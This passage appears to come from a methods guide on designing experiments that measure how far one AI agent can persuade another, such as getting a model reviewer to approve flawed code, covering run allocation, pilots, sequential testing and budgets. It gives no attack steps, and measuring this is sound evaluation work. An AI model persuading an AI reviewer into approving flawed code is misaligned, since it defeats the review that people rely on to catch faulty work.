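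If new items are available, testing many pairs is a reason to write more items, because each item's cost is divided among the pairs that use it. When 18 pairs share every item, the cost per pair is an eighteenth of the item's cost, and the best number of replicates per pair in the example falls from 4.5 to about 1.

### Dividing runs between the arms

An arm with noisier outcomes should have more runs, and so should an arm with cheaper runs. If v₁ and v₀ are the variances of a single run in the influence and comparison arms, and c₁ and c₀ are the costs, the best ratio is

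n₁/n₀ = √[(v₁/v₀) × (c₀/c₁)]

For approval rates of 10% and 5% at equal cost, the ratio is about 1.4, but this reduces the variance by only 2% compared with equal arms. Costs can matter more. If comparison runs cost a quarter as much, perhaps because they end earlier, the comparison arm should be about 1.45 times as large as the influence arm. (Ending them earlier can also bias the effect, as in the review tests.)

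When k influence arms share one comparison arm, each comparison run improves k estimates. With n runs in each influence arm, rn in the comparison arm and equal variances, the total number of runs times the variance of each effect is proportional to

(k + r)(1 + 1/r) = k + 1 + r + k/r

For a fixed total number of runs, the variance of each estimated effect is smallest when the comparison arm has √k times as many runs as each of the k influence arms. With three influence arms and 400 runs, the comparison arm should have about 146 runs and each influence arm about 85. The variance of each effect is then 7% lower than with 100 runs in every arm. The larger comparison arm also lowers the correlation between the three estimates from 0.50 to 0.37, because they share less chance error.

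If the comparison arm is less noisy, it can be smaller. The rule becomes r = √(k × v₀/v₁), where v₀ and v₁ are the outcome variances in the comparison and influence arms. In the review tests of Smith and colleagues, receivers approved about 8% of requests in the comparison arm and 14% to 40% in the three influence arms. The best ratio is therefore about 1.1, so their equal arms were close to ideal. On the research forum, they planned 51 comparison runs per pair and 102 in each of two influence conditions, a ratio of 0.5. The receiver changed direction in about 4% of comparison runs and about 25% of influence runs, so the best ratio is about 0.6 and the planned ratio loses almost no precision.

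### Two choices made to save money

In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-4o agents play four games under eight communication conditions, ranging from silence to English to strings of numbers. Each agent had a cooperative or selfish personality, which made three types of pair. They repeated every combination 50 times for one-round games but only 20 times for ten-round games, to save money. Each game still took 4,800 rounds in its ten-round version, compared with 1,200 in its one-round version.

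The cut made the standard errors about 1.6 times as large. If about half of the choices are cooperative, the minimum detectable difference between two communication conditions rises from 20–28 percentage points to 31–44. (The lower figures assume that the two players' choices are independent, and the higher ones that they always match.)

Buscemi and colleagues report that the conditions differed more in the repeated games, but chance could explain part of this because averages vary more in smaller samples. If eight conditions had no effect and cooperation was near 50%, the gap between the highest and lowest averages would typically be 14 to 20 percentage points with 50 repetitions and 23 to 32 with 20.

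The study's comparison of cooperation levels in repeated games also uses only the tenth round, which the players knew was the last. The other nine rounds cost money but add no measurements to that comparison. Leaving out the three conditions with hexadecimal numbers would have paid for 32 repetitions of each of the other five.

Laustsen and colleagues instead limited the number of texts, using at most 7,000 in each of the seven groups that make up an influence score. This cap reduced precision very little, because the groups count equally toward the score and the smallest ones contribute most of the noise. With llama-8b as receiver and llama-70b as sender in the sarcasm test, the groups range from 7 to 7,000 cases. If effects vary equally within every group, a cap of 700 would have removed 89% of the cases and raised the standard error by less than 2%.

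Because of limited computing power, Laustsen and colleagues tested changes of prompt and temperature on only one of the three tasks, and mostly on one pair of models. They found that the choice of prompt can matter a great deal, so more of these tests would have been valuable and might have been a better use of the budget.

### Starting with a pilot

In a two-stage design, the researcher spends part of the budget on a pilot, uses it to estimate the costs and variances, and then plans the main study. Mustahsan and colleagues found that the share of variance between questions became stable after 8 to 16 runs per question on structured tasks, but took at least 32 on complex reasoning.

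M can be chosen roughly. If the pilot estimate of the ratio of run variance to item variance is off by a factor of four, M will be twice or half its best value, and the study will cost only 12% more for the same precision. The total number of runs is more sensitive to errors in the pilot estimates, because it is proportional to the variance itself.

The researcher can usually include pilot runs in the final analysis if the pilot was used only to estimate costs and variances. If the researcher also used it to choose a persuasive prompt or a promising pair of agents, the final analysis should exclude those runs, because a prompt or pair is more likely to be chosen when its pilot runs happened to show a large effect.

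### Checking the results early

It is tempting to test the data after every hundred runs and stop as soon as the result is significant. With an ordinary test, this produces too many false positives. Suppose the sender has no influence. After the first 100 runs per arm, 5% of studies will be significant by chance. The other 95% continue, and some of them will cross the threshold later:

| Equally spaced tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
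|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

The chance of a false positive grows more slowly with repeated tests on accumulating data than with separate experiments, because each test includes the earlier data. But a researcher who never stops testing will eventually find a statistically significant result, even if there is no effect.

*Group-sequential tests* fix the number of checks in advance and raise the thresholds, so that the overall false positive rate stays at 5%. The Pocock design uses the same threshold at every check, while the O'Brien–Fleming design makes it very hard to stop early. For a rise in approvals from 5% to 10%, with one check halfway and 80% power:

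| Design | Standard errors needed, halfway and at the end | Most runs per arm | Average runs per arm if the effect exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | –, 1.96 | 430 | 430 |
| Pocock | 2.18, 2.18 | 477 | 367 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 2.80, 1.98 | 433 | 388 |

Stopping early exaggerates the estimated effect, as low power does. Under the Pocock design, 46% of studies would stop halfway, and their estimates would average about 7 points when the true effect is 5.

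A *confidence sequence* allows the researcher to check after every run and stop at any time. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true effect. One common version, for n independent runs per arm, is approximately

estimate ± SE × √[(1 + 1/t) × (ln(1 + t) + 6)], with t = n/51

The number 51 makes the interval narrowest, relative to the standard error, near 430 runs. There it extends 3.04 standard errors to each side, instead of the usual 1.96. At 100 runs it extends about 3.3. To guarantee 80% power at a given sample size, a study needs nearly twice as many runs as with a single test, although a large effect will often let it stop much sooner. This method suits evaluations with no planned end, such as regular tests of a deployed reviewer. If the researcher can name two or three dates for checking, a group-sequential test needs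 fewer runs.

### Moving runs to the most promising pairs

*Adaptive allocation* uses early results to decide how to assign the next runs. It helps find the receiver that is easiest to influence, because the researcher can soon stop testing receivers that are clearly harder to influence, but it biases the estimates.

Suppose 18 ordered pairs all have a true effect of 5 points. After 100 runs per arm, each estimate has a standard error of 3.7 points, so the highest of the 18 estimates will average nearly 12 points. If the researcher then gives that pair another 100 runs per arm, the estimate from all the pair's runs will average 8.4 points. The estimate from the new runs alone will average 5, so the researcher should report the effect size from only those runs.

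Estimates for abandoned pairs tend to be too low, because a pair whose early estimate is low by chance gets no further runs to correct it. Every stage needs new comparison runs, in case the provider changes the model between stages.

### One budget, three designs

Suppose a researcher has $1,300 for the code review with one ordered pair. Each run has eight 500-token messages and resends 2,000 tokens of instructions and policy at every turn, which costs $0.50 without caching. Each new piece of flawed code costs $5. Persuasion raises the approval rate from 5% to 10% on average, but the effect has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across items. The item variance is then 0.01 and the run variance is 0.1275, so the best M is √(5 × 12.75), or about 8.

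| Items | Runs per item, in each arm | Minimum detectable effect for flawed code in general, points | Minimum detectable effect for only the items tested, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 125 | 10.4 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 8 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 216 | 1 | 7.1 | 6.8 |

Only the design with 100 items has 80% power to detect a 5-point effect on flawed code in general. The design with ten items gives the most precise answer about those ten items, but is the worst of the three for any wider claim. Using each item once wastes money for either kind of claim, because the researcher spends $1,080 on new items and only $216 on runs.

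The same $1,300 would pay for 42 items with one 64-turn run in each arm. The minimum detectable effect would be about 16 points, or 10 with caching. This design makes sense if the researcher wants to study long conversations or expects influence to grow severalfold after the eighth turn.
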